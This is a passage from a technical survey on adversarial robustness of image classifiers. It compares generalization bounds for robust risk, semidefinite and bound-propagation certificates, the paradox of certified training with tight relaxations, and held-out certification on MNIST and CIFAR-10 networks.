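| Yin and colleagues | Semidefinite surrogate | One | Spectral norms, sum of absolute first-layer weights, lengths of output weight vectors | Logarithmic | Computable with semidefinite programmes |
| Khim and Loh | Tree transform | Any number | Frobenius and row norms in the first layer, absolute row sums above | None | Computable by interval propagation |
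| Awasthi and colleagues | Worst-case | One | Norms of both weight matrices | $\sqrt m$ | Empirical robust risk, NP-hard in general |
| Xiao and colleagues (2026) | Worst-case | Any number | Frobenius norms or absolute row sums | $m$ | Same |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Worst-case | Any number | Mainly spectral and Frobenius norms | Logarithmic, but with an extra $\sqrt d$ | Same |
| Xiao and colleagues (2024) | Worst-case | Any number | Spectral norms and sums of absolute weights | Logarithmic | Same |

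Awasthi and colleagues analysed the worst-case loss of networks with one hidden layer directly. Their more general bound has the width factor shown in the table. According to *Bridging the Gap*, they also have a bound that does not depend on width but needs additional assumptions.

For networks with $L$ weight matrices, Xiao and colleagues obtain an adversarial Rademacher complexity of at most order

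$$\frac{(b+\varepsilon)\,m\sqrt{L\log L}\,\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of the $j$th matrix, $b$ limits the size of the inputs, and $m$ counts the input as a layer. This form applies to $\ell_p$ perturbations with $p\le2$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, they measure each input by its largest coordinate, and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$. If they limit absolute row sums instead of Frobenius norms, this extra factor disappears.

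The product $m\sqrt L$ comes from the square root of the total number of weights. For one hidden layer, the bound is smaller in order than Awasthi and colleagues' general bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity is at least a constant times $(b+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. A better proof might therefore remove the factors for width and depth, but any bound that covers all these cases must include the product of norms.

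Mustafa and colleagues avoid the factor $m$ by covering the set of perturbations with a fine grid and adding every grid point to every training example. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, but only the square root of its logarithm enters the bound, which leaves a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Their bound grows logarithmically with the number of classes $K$, compared with the factor $K$ in Khim and Loh's multiclass bound.

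The grid method also applies to attacks that neither surrogate covers. Mustafa and colleagues analyse an adversary who rotates or shears an image. Four numbers describe such a transformation, so the set of perturbations has only four dimensions and the bound depends on $d$ only logarithmically. A small rotation can change individual pixels by a large amount, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball big enough to include it would also include many images that look quite different from the original.

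The bound in *Bridging the Gap* removes the factor $m$ and the factor $\sqrt d$ from the grid. Its proof uses a cover of each layer's weights that works for all permitted perturbations at once. The result has the same form as the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for networks without an adversary, but it mainly differs in replacing the limit $b$ on the length of the inputs with a limit on the length of the perturbed inputs. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, this limit can be as large as $b+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, so some dependence on dimension remains.

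These results weaken the original case for surrogates, since the direct bounds show that the robust gap vanishes as $n$ grows with the other quantities fixed. Surrogates still have one clear advantage because their training loss is computable.

### Computing the training term in a direct bound

Each direct bound, including the one by Awasthi and colleagues, starts from $R_{\text{rob},n}$, which is hard to compute. In practice, researchers substitute the loss under PGD, which can only underestimate the true value.

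Suppose that $\tilde c_n$ is also 0.10 in the invented example. The PGD-trained network has an empirical robust risk of 0.08, so a direct bound limits its robust risk to 0.18, just above the true value of 0.17. If we substitute the loss under PGD, which is 0.02, we get 0.12, which is not a valid bound because it is below the true value.

Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate, which has the same problem. For a smooth version of the ramp loss, their excess terms shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, if the empirical robust risk is zero. With 50,000 examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.0045 and $1/n$ is 0.00002. An adversarially trained network may have zero loss under PGD on its training set, but this does not prove that its empirical robust risk is zero. A certificate can prove that by guaranteeing a large enough margin on every training example.

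More generally, we can combine a surrogate with a direct bound. Since $R_{\text{rob},n}\le R_{\text{sur},n}$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}\;\le\;R_{\text{sur},n}+\tilde c_n .$$

This requires computing the surrogate on the training set, but we no longer need to know the complexity of the surrogate losses. Any valid certificate works, including one too complicated for a Rademacher analysis, and different examples can use different certificates. For a small enough network, an exact solver such as Reluplex could remove the slack.

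For a given surrogate, the combined bound is better than the original one only if $\tilde c_n$ is smaller than $\hat c_n$, which the proofs do not guarantee. Khim and Loh's bound and the row-sum version of Xiao and colleagues' bound can be compared fairly directly, because for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the part due to the adversary contains the factor $\varepsilon\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$ in both. For a binary network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, Khim and Loh's bound multiplies this factor by about 2.2, and Xiao and colleagues' bound multiplies it by about 20,000.

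Most of that difference comes from the direct bound's constant of 24 and its square root of the number of weights, which is about 626. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound contains neither, so the worst-case losses may be much less complex than the direct bound implies. Until someone proves a tighter bound, the tree transform can give the better guarantee for a network with little slack, even though it replaces the worst-case loss with a larger one.

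## How large the slack is on trained networks

We usually can't compute the slack directly for a network of realistic size, because that would require the worst-case loss. But we can bracket the worst-case error on any set of test images. It is at least the error under an attack and at most the certified error, which is the share of images for which an upper bound can't rule out a permitted perturbation that changes the answer. If the two figures are close, the bound has little slack and the attack misses few errors.

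A tight bound also helps measure the slack in a looser one. If an attack causes 15% error and a tight bound gives a certified error of 20%, the worst-case error lies between the two. A looser bound that gives a certified error of 90% for the same network therefore has 70 to 75 percentage points of slack.

### A semidefinite relaxation for several layers

The original semidefinite certificate limits the gradient over the whole input space, and it works only for one hidden layer. The relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues introduced later in 2018 describes the neurons' values instead. It uses the fact that $z=\max(0,a)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

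$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $a$, and the inequalities select the larger. Similarly, a number $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$. The attack problem therefore consists of linear and quadratic conditions on the inputs and the neurons' outputs. As in the original certificate, the relaxation puts all products of these numbers in a matrix and drops the requirement that the matrix have rank one, which leaves a semidefinite programme to solve.

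This programme is solved separately for each input, so a steep gradient far from that input no longer matters. It also extends to networks of any depth, because each condition involves only a layer and the one before it, and so no cubic terms arise.

The two-neuron network $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, which Raghunathan and colleagues also use as an illustration, shows the difference. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, we consider the highest score the adversary can reach from $(0,0)$ and the lowest from $(1,0)$. The linear relaxation in the table replaces each ReLU with the triangle bounded by $z=0$, $z=a$ and a line across the top.

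| Method | Highest score from $(0,0)$ | Lowest score from $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-layer semidefinite relaxation | 1.21 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gradient-based certificate | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| Interval propagation | 2 | 0 |

At $(1,0)$, the condition $z\ge a$ is enough to make the new relaxation exact, because the two outputs add up to at least $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which is at least 1. At $(0,0)$, both neurons can switch on or off. The semidefinite programme then replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with vectors of length at most $\varepsilon$, and its maximum is

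$$\max\Big(\langle e,x_1\rangle+\tfrac12\|x_1+x_2\|_2+\tfrac12\|x_1-x_2\|_2\Big)=(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $e$ is a unit vector that stands for the number 1. The linear relaxation gives $3\varepsilon$ because it treats the two neurons separately once the input is fixed.

For a single ReLU, the linear relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. For example, a neuron whose input is between $-5.5$ and $-4.5$ always outputs zero. The linear relaxation gives exactly zero, but the semidefinite one allows an output of up to 0.0125. The semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter for many neurons because it handles them jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and 1, $m$ neurons, and random weights of plus or minus one. The linear relaxation's upper bound on the sum of the neurons' outputs is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is at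 most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. With as many neurons as inputs, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite one grows like $\sqrt d$. Interval propagation gives $md$, so the linear relaxation improves on it by a factor of two at most.

For deeper networks, the relaxation also needs a range for every neuron in the intermediate layers. It represents each neuron's value as a vector, and the next layer's output can be far too large if that vector is long but points mostly away from $e$. A range limits the vector's length. Raghunathan and colleagues compute the ranges by interval propagation, which is loose but sufficient for this purpose. Without the ranges, the certified error exceeded 90%.

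### Brackets for three MNIST networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three networks that had not been trained for it. Two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One came from their earlier work on the gradient-based certificate, and the other from Kolter and Wong, who trained it on a linear-programme bound. Raghunathan and colleagues trained the third, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, against PGD with a radius of 0.3. They evaluated all three on the same 1,000 random test images with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.1.

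| Error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Trained on gradient-based certificate | Trained on linear bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified, multi-layer semidefinite | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified, linear | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified, gradient-based | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |

The first two rows bracket the worst-case error to within 5, 2 and 9 points, which lets us measure the slack of the older bounds:

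| Slack, in percentage points | Trained on gradient-based certificate | Trained on linear bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | 77–82 | 2–4 | 82–91 |
| Gradient-based certificate | 15–20 | 73–75 | Not applicable |

Much of the 35% certificate for the first network was therefore slack, even though training had minimised that bound. The linear bound was much tighter on the network trained on it. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to that network having fewer neurons that can switch between active and inactive within the ball, since the linear relaxation is exact for neurons that cannot. On a typical input, 20% of the hidden neurons could switch in that network, compared with 75% in the network trained on the gradient-based certificate.

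The PGD-trained network is the most relevant to ordinary adversarial training. Its worst-case error is at most 18%, but the linear bound certifies practically none of the images. The linear relaxation started from the interval limits and can only tighten them, so interval propagation certifies practically none either, and therefore neither does the tree transform. The tree surrogate has a slack of about 82 to 91 percentage points on this network, so a generalization bound based on it would be almost useless.

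Some of the remaining 9 points may be due to the weakness of the attack. Raghunathan and colleagues measured the margin left after PGD. It averaged 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones, many of which were close to being misclassified. A stronger attack might therefore succeed on some of the uncertified images, which would raise the lower end of the bracket.

Computing such a tight bound took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear bound. At that rate, certifying all 60,000 MNIST training images would take almost three years on one machine. The proposal to combine a certificate on the training set with a direct bound on the complexity of the worst-case losses allows any certificate in principle, but the tightest ones are practical only for small samples.

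Exact solvers were improving at the same time. Raghunathan and colleagues report that Tjeng and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming to certify an error of 7.2% at the same radius for a convolutional network trained against PGD. For the network trained on the gradient-based certificate, they certified an error of 30%, which is looser than the semidefinite result of 20%.

### When the relaxation is exact

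The small network above has no slack at one input and some at another. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) investigates when the multi-layer relaxation is exact. The paper studies the smallest Euclidean perturbation that makes a wrong class win, but it proves exactness for a restricted version in which the perturbation must bring the outputs of the last hidden layer to within a distance $r$ of a chosen target.

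Even for a single neuron, the relaxation can be exact or loose. At $x=-1$ the ReLU outputs 0, and the perturbation must bring the output within $r$ of 1. With $r=0.4$, the output has to reach 0.6, so the smallest perturbation is 1.6, and the relaxation gives the same value. With $r=0.8$, the output only has to reach 0.2, so the smallest perturbation is 1.2, but the relaxation gives 1.04. For a starting point of $x=-1$, the relaxation is loose for every $r$ from 0.5 up to 1.

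For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if $r$ is small compared with the target's smallest coordinate and the weight matrix satisfies further conditions. These assumptions are quite restrictive for a trained network, although the paper calls them mild. They require $r$ to be less than half of the target's smallest coordinate, so every hidden neuron must be active at any solution, and the network is linear there. Trained ReLU networks usually have many inactive neurons. The restricted problem approaches the original one only as $r$ goes to infinity, and Zhang notes that the relaxation of the original problem is often loose in practice.

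With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually loose even for the restricted problem. The paper proves it is tight only in the trivial case where the unperturbed input already meets the target. This looseness is consistent with the wider bracket for the PGD-trained network, which has three hidden layers, though that network was also trained differently from the others.

A loose lower bound on the margin can still certify an image, because it only has to be positive. Slack therefore doesn't prevent certification when the true worst-case margin is larger than the slack.

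### Larger networks and Euclidean perturbations

The computation needed to solve a full semidefinite programme grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons. Their method reaches 65,000 by using semidefinite duality to improve linear bound propagation, which needs less computation. Linear bound propagation passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network instead of constant ones.

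Ordinary bound propagation is loose for perturbations of limited Euclidean length because it first encloses the ball of permitted inputs in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the linear bounds must hold for perturbations much longer than the adversary can make. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of these bounds but recomputes their constants for the ball, which adds one parameter per layer.

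For example, let $f(x)=-\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$, with $x$ within distance 1 of the origin. Ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound $-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-1$, which has a minimum of $-1.71$ over this region. The improved version has the same slope but a constant of $-0.71$, so its minimum is $-1.41$, which is the true minimum of $f$.

Chiu and colleagues measured the share of the first 200 test images that each method could prove robust and compared it with accuracy under PGD. They retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds. The table gives some of their results. The product-of-norms column uses spectral norms, and the last two columns show ordinary bound propagation with and without a search that splits the problem into cases.

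| Network and Euclidean radius | Accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | Product of norms | Bound propagation with splitting, best of three | Bound propagation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 41% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep, 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% | 39.5% | 31.5% | 22.5% |
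| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 6% | 2.5% |

On the six CIFAR-10 networks, SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy was 4.5 to 10 points below the accuracy under PGD. On the fully connected MNIST network, a full semidefinite programme did far better than SDP-CROWN, certifying 53% of images, one point below accuracy under PGD. But it took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for every other network in the comparison.

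In these results, the simplest nontrivial surrogate, the product of norms, has a slack of 16 to 25 points on ConvLarge, which is much less than one might expect for a network with nine layers of weights. It does better than elaborate methods that start from a box because it uses Euclidean lengths throughout. But it also has an advantage here, because the retraining penalises exactly the quantity that makes this surrogate loose.

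The radii are also small. On a CIFAR-10 image, the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 that Xiao and colleagues used for VGG-19 allows changes with up to 55 times the Euclidean length allowed by a Euclidean limit of 8/255. The 63.5% for ConvLarge is therefore weak evidence about certified robustness in the more common $\ell_\infty$ setting.

### Training on the surrogate

The brackets above show that a surrogate can be tight on a network trained to suit it. Certified training is meant to produce such networks by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With interval propagation, the training loss is the empirical surrogate risk of the multiclass tree transform, so training directly reduces the first term of a surrogate generalization bound.

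One would expect a tighter surrogate to work better, but the opposite often happens. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared interval propagation with four tighter methods:

- **hBox** keeps exact linear expressions for neurons that cannot switch and uses intervals for the rest.
- **DeepZ** encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. It is equivalent to Kolter and Wong's bound.
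- **CROWN** has the same upper line as DeepZ but chooses between two lower lines, depending on the neuron's range.
- **CROWN-IBP (R)** uses intervals for the intermediate layers and CROWN for the final bound.

To measure tightness, they certified one ordinarily trained MNIST network at many radii and computed the area under the resulting curve. They then trained convolutional networks with each method and certified each network with the method used to train it. The radii in the table are $\ell_\infty$ limits.

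| Method | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | Out of memory |

Interval propagation is the loosest method but gives the highest certified accuracy in every column. The fully connected networks had one exception, on FashionMNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and interval propagation reached 40.4%.

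The explanation has to lie in the optimisation. If one bound is never looser than another, the best network under it has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network under the other. For example, hBox is never looser than interval propagation, so perfect training with hBox would give at least as high a certified accuracy. Gradient descent evidently fails to find the best networks under the tighter bounds.

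### Why tighter bounds can be harder to minimise

Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties other than tightness. The first is continuity, meaning whether the bound changes gradually with the weights. Consider a neuron with output $1+\max(0,x+w)$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and $w$ is a trainable number. For any $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the lowest output is 1. CROWN uses the lower line $z=0$ if $w\le0$, which gives the correct bound of 1. If $w$ is positive, it switches to the line $z=x+w$, and the bound becomes $w$. As $w$ rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0. At $w=0.1$, the gradient shows that increasing $w$ slowly improves the bound, but it doesn't reflect the much better bound of 1 available at $w\le0$.

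Interval propagation is exact in this example, although CROWN is usually much tighter. The bounds from interval propagation and DeepZ always change continuously with the weights, while those from CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox can jump when a neuron's range crosses a threshold.

The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights a distance $\delta$ in a fixed direction, interval limits are piecewise linear in $\delta$. DeepZ and CROWN use upper lines with slope $u/(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the neuron's range. These ratios combine from layer to layer, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with five layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of about five billion. This is only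 an upper limit, but such functions can have many poor local optima.

Only interval propagation is both continuous and insensitive, which matches its success in the table. This match is weak evidence by itself, because there are only five methods and they differ in many ways. A more controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports the role of continuity. They loosened the intervals by moving both ends outwards before every ReLU. In one version, both ends moved by a fixed amount $\omega$. In the others, the amount varied up to $\omega$ and jumped as the weights changed, so the intervals were always at least as tight as in the fixed version.

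Frequent jumps can do much more harm than loose bounds. On MNIST with $\omega=1$, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%, and a version with few jumps reached 81.8%, as expected from its tighter bounds. But the version with the most jumps reached only 57.0%. With $\omega=2$, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, about what one gets by always giving the same answer, while the fixed version still reached 73.4%.

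They also tried to repair the tighter methods by changing the lines around the ReLU. Removing one defect often introduced another, and none of the modified methods outperformed interval propagation.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the optimisation and left the bounds alone. They replace the training loss $L(\theta)$ at weights $\theta$ with its average over nearby weights,

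$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

Averaging replaces the jump in the bound with a steep but continuous slope. In the one-neuron example with $\sigma=0.1$, the averaged bound at $w=0$ is about 0.54, halfway down that slope, and the gradient to the right of the jump now depends on values to the left of it. Balauca and colleagues prove that, under mild growth conditions, the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable and its local optima are less sharp.

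The average cannot be computed exactly, so two methods estimate it from random samples. PGPE needs only values of the loss, while RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows the certified accuracies from the paper's main illustration, where DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

| Training bound | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
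| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the order reverses and the tightest bound gives the best network. This is good evidence that the paradox comes from optimisation, because the bounds did not change. The practical gain here is small, however, with the best smoothed result beating ordinary interval training by 0.65 points. The method also needs a suitable $\sigma$. On a small convolutional network, a value of $5\times10^{-5}$ removed a poor local minimum, while a value ten times as large flattened the loss almost completely.

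### The price of training with intervals

Interval training reduces slack by producing networks for which interval bounds are accurate. In principle, this need not exclude any useful function. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that, for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and interval propagation through that network also gives accurate bounds. But the theorem doesn't limit the network's size or how hard it is to find by gradient descent.

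Wide intervals act as a severe penalty on the weights. Balauca and colleagues observe that interval training limits a network's effective capacity and lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The most successful recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with adversarial training and use intervals that are too narrow to be valid. Their training loss is no longer a surrogate adversarial loss, since it may be smaller than the worst-case loss. A certificate for the finished network is still valid if it is computed with a valid bound.

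On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, Jovanović and colleagues used interval training to reach a certified accuracy of 29.0% with a four-layer convolutional network. Good adversarial training reaches about 60% under attack at the same radius. Developers therefore had to choose between a lower accuracy that holds for every permitted attack and a higher one that holds only for the attacks tried. The 31-point difference does not measure slack, because the networks are different and the adversarially trained ones are typically larger.

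Jovanović and colleagues confirm that adversarially trained networks usually have low certified accuracy under each of the five bounds. The small PGD-trained MNIST network was an exception only because a much tighter and slower method could certify it.

### How large the complexity terms are

A useful generalization bound requires a small complexity term as well as a low surrogate training loss. The complexity term depends on the norms of the weights, which Xiao and colleagues measured for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Their main figure shows the product of the layers' Frobenius norms on a scale from $10^{10}$ to $10^{16}$. The bound contains this product divided by the margin $\gamma$, which they set to the 5th percentile of the margins on the training images. These margins are mostly between 4 and 9, so dividing by $\gamma$ lowers the product by less than a factor of ten.

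Xiao and colleagues also give one exact figure, $6.01\times10^{12}$, which was the smallest value they found when they varied the weight decay for an adversarially trained VGG-16. They call it a weight norm, but it seems to be the ratio of the product to the margin, because the product kept falling at weight decays beyond the one that gave this minimum.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, doubling their multiclass complexity bound, as the generalization inequality requires, gives

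$$\frac{96\sqrt d\,(b+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{N\log(3L)}\;\frac{\prod_j\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma},$$

where $b$ is the largest pixel value and $N$ the number of weights in a fully connected network with $L$ layers. Take $d=3072$, $b=1$, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $n=50{,}000$, and use the smallest measured ratio. Even if we leave out the square root that contains $N$, the term is about $1.5\times10^{14}$. To bring it below 1, one would need around $10^{33}$ training images. With VGG-16's roughly 15 million weights, the omitted factor adds another three to four orders of magnitude.

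The product of $6\times10^{12}$ comes from multiplying moderate norms over 16 layers, with an average of only about 6 per layer. Its size has little to do with the adversary. Standard training gave $1.90\times10^{12}$, so the corresponding bound for an ordinary network is useless too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of norm-based bounds.

The tree transform's bound is no tighter on these networks. It uses absolute row sums, and Xiao and colleagues plot their product for VGG-16, divided by the margin, on a scale of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$. At the lower figure, the adversary's part of Khim and Loh's multiclass term would be around $6\times10^{18}$. Interval training might produce much smaller row sums, since they determine how wide the intervals become. Reducing them by a factor of 15 in each of 16 layers would bring the adversary's part below 1, but a network with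 such small weights may be unable to fit the data.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the bounds can still explain which networks generalize better, even though their values are far too large. They split each bound into the weight ratio and a constant that depends on the width, depth, sample size and perturbation radius. For VGG-19, the generalization gap on clean images is larger after adversarial training than after standard training, and the adversarially trained network's gap on attacked images is larger still. The bounds for these three cases increase in the same order.

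The predicted gaps fall in the same order as the measured ones, but their sizes differ. The second and third cases use the same network, so only the constant in the bound changes. The measured gap grew by a factor of 2.2 between them, while Xiao and colleagues' bound predicts a factor of more than 5,000, mainly because their proof for the adversarial case introduces the network's width. If the factors missing from their lower bound were removed, the predicted increase would be about 3%. The theory therefore identifies plausible influences on the gap but doesn't yet predict how strong they are.

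### Certifying held-out images

A held-out test of one finished network needs no complexity term. By Hoeffding's inequality, with $n'$ held-out images and 99% confidence, the certified error on the whole distribution exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100}{2n'}}.$$

On 1,000 random test images, Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a certified error of 18%. The sampling correction is 4.8 points, so the robust error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is at most 22.8%, with 99% confidence. This is a meaningful guarantee for a network trained only against an ordinary attack. On Chiu and colleagues' 200 images, ConvLarge had a certified error of 36.5%, and the correction is 10.7 points. If we treat these images as a random sample, the robust error is at most 47.2% for Euclidean perturbations of 8/255. Certifying 10,000 images would reduce the correction to 1.5 points, but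 at 73 seconds per image it would take more than eight days on one GPU.

The formula applies to a network chosen without looking at the held-out images. Ordinary model selection, which uses those images to choose the best of $k$ networks, replaces $\log 100$ with $\log(100k)$. For 10,000 images and $k=100$, this raises the correction only from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

In the tables above, every certified figure that comes with an attack result is for test images. Certifying the training images too would show the generalization gap of the surrogate loss, which Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh bound. This would take little compute with interval propagation. One could then vary the norms of the weights and check whether the gap changes with them, without knowing the worst-case loss.
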